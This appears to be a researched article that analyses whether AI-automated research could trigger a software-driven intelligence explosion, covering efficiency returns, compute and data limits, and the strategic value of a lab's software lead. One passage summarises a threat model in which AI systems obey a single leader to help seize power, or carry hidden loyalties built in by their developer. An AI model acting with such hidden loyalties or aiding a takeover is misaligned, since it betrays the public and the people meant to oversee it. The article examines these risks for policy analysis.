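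AI capability seems to be growing fast enough for an explosion. By METR's measurements, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining research work. Efficiency, with an r of 1.07 in the first table, is more likely to be the obstacle. The conditions for capability and efficiency were both met in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

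A fixed stock of chips could also weaken new algorithms directly, if the best ones pay off mainly in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With A and T both at 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows as well. In a milder case, Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r. Even the highest central estimate, 1.89, would then fall to 0.95.

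But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab with no prospect of more chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. Past data can't show how much such a search would find.

### New methods without a library

Forethought accepts that automated research will run into shortages of data, but argues that these would only delay an intelligence explosion. The difficulties come from the data's coverage and quality more than its quantity, because a lab can reuse the same training text in every experiment.

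Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on a vast number of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. When AI systems invent its successor, no such material will exist. A model could write a paper about the new method and train the next model on it, but current models need to see an idea in many settings before they can use it well. An AI system might match human researchers on methods that humans developed but fall behind them on its own inventions. AI labs would have to generate many varied examples, which takes compute, or find ways for models to learn from fewer.

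Data quality becomes harder to improve once AI outperforms the experts who supply the data. AI systems then have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking for a long time about a problem and training the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Forethought expects this to work because hard problems are often easier to set and check than to solve. That is much more true of mathematics and code than of choosing a research direction.

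Forethought argues that these delays lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so successive steps still get shorter. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, a 50 percent delay turns them into 18, 13.5 and about 10. The conclusion depends on the proportional delay staying constant. If the first step had no delay and the slowdown factor then grew by a third at each step, because every new method was further from anything people had written about, all three would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought expects the slowdown to shrink instead, because the lack of human writing to learn from should stop mattering once AI can learn from a few examples.

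Data-efficient learning is thus the main assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much more data-efficient the training of language models has become. A teenager has heard or read something like 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 11 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as many. Q Labs' tenfold improvement would close only a small part of that gap, and like most known methods it saved data by spending compute, the input that a software-only explosion can't increase. (A language model also learns far more facts than a teenager, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.)

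On the other side, models already learn quickly from material in their input, without retraining. People learn much more efficiently, which shows that it is possible. Learning methods also tend to work outside the field that produced them. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control, and AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go. So if automated researchers found an efficient method using only digital tasks, it would probably work for other jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would then provide about 300 years of experience in an occupation. A convincing early sign of such a method would be a new model that learns an unfamiliar programming language from one manual as well as a good programmer does, without extra training compute.

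### What a software lead would be worth

When software progress accelerates, the same lead in time gives a larger advantage in efficiency. Suppose two labs have equal numbers of chips and make the same progress, but one is four months behind. Their first doubling of efficiency takes nine months, and r is 1.89. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. After the leader's seventh doubling, a little over two years later, it is 5.4 times as efficient. If compute limits research to twice its original speed, the four-month lead never makes the leader's software more than about 1.9 times as efficient.

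Real followers can also copy the leader by training on its models' answers. But a leader whose progress is accelerating would have good reason to use its best models internally instead of selling them, which would deprive competitors of those answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with only a small gap in technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

Chips would still matter in a rapid acceleration, because they determine how many automated researchers each side can run. The stock each side owns at the start would matter a great deal, while export controls that slow a rival's purchases over five years would do little during an acceleration that lasts one. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so American labs as a group would begin with a large advantage. If compute limits progress instead, rivals have time to build data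 centres and governments to notice and respond.

The lead could also shift power within a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize control of even an established democracy. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems could replace them and obey one leader, or could have hidden loyalties that their developer built in. A few people with sole access to the best models could also gain an overwhelming advantage in cyberattacks, weapons design and planning. A software explosion makes this last danger worse, because a company's internal models could become far more capable than any that the public or most officials had seen.

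There are good reasons to doubt that a software lead would bring political control so directly. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow, easily checked work such as programming and mathematics than across the whole economy. Running a country takes weapons, buildings and people's compliance as well as software, and armed forces adopt new systems slowly. A company's data centres are easy to find, and a government can cut off their power. These objections are weaker if the person seeking control is a head of government, who already commands the armed forces and could order a company to cooperate, or if AI has spread through the army and civil service before an acceleration begins.

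*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends acting before any one group gets far ahead, by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best models available to many parties. Wider access makes such a lead harder to gain, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal the models.

Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to slow an explosion could instead target the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run. In the model, reducing the returns on efficiency research by about 6 percent from the central estimate would prevent an explosion. But the range around that estimate is 0.45 to 2.52. At the lower end no intervention is necessary, and at the upper end governments would have to reduce the returns by 60 percent. Labs could narrow the range by publishing each year how much compute their models need for a fixed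 set of tasks, and how much labour and compute went into the improvement.
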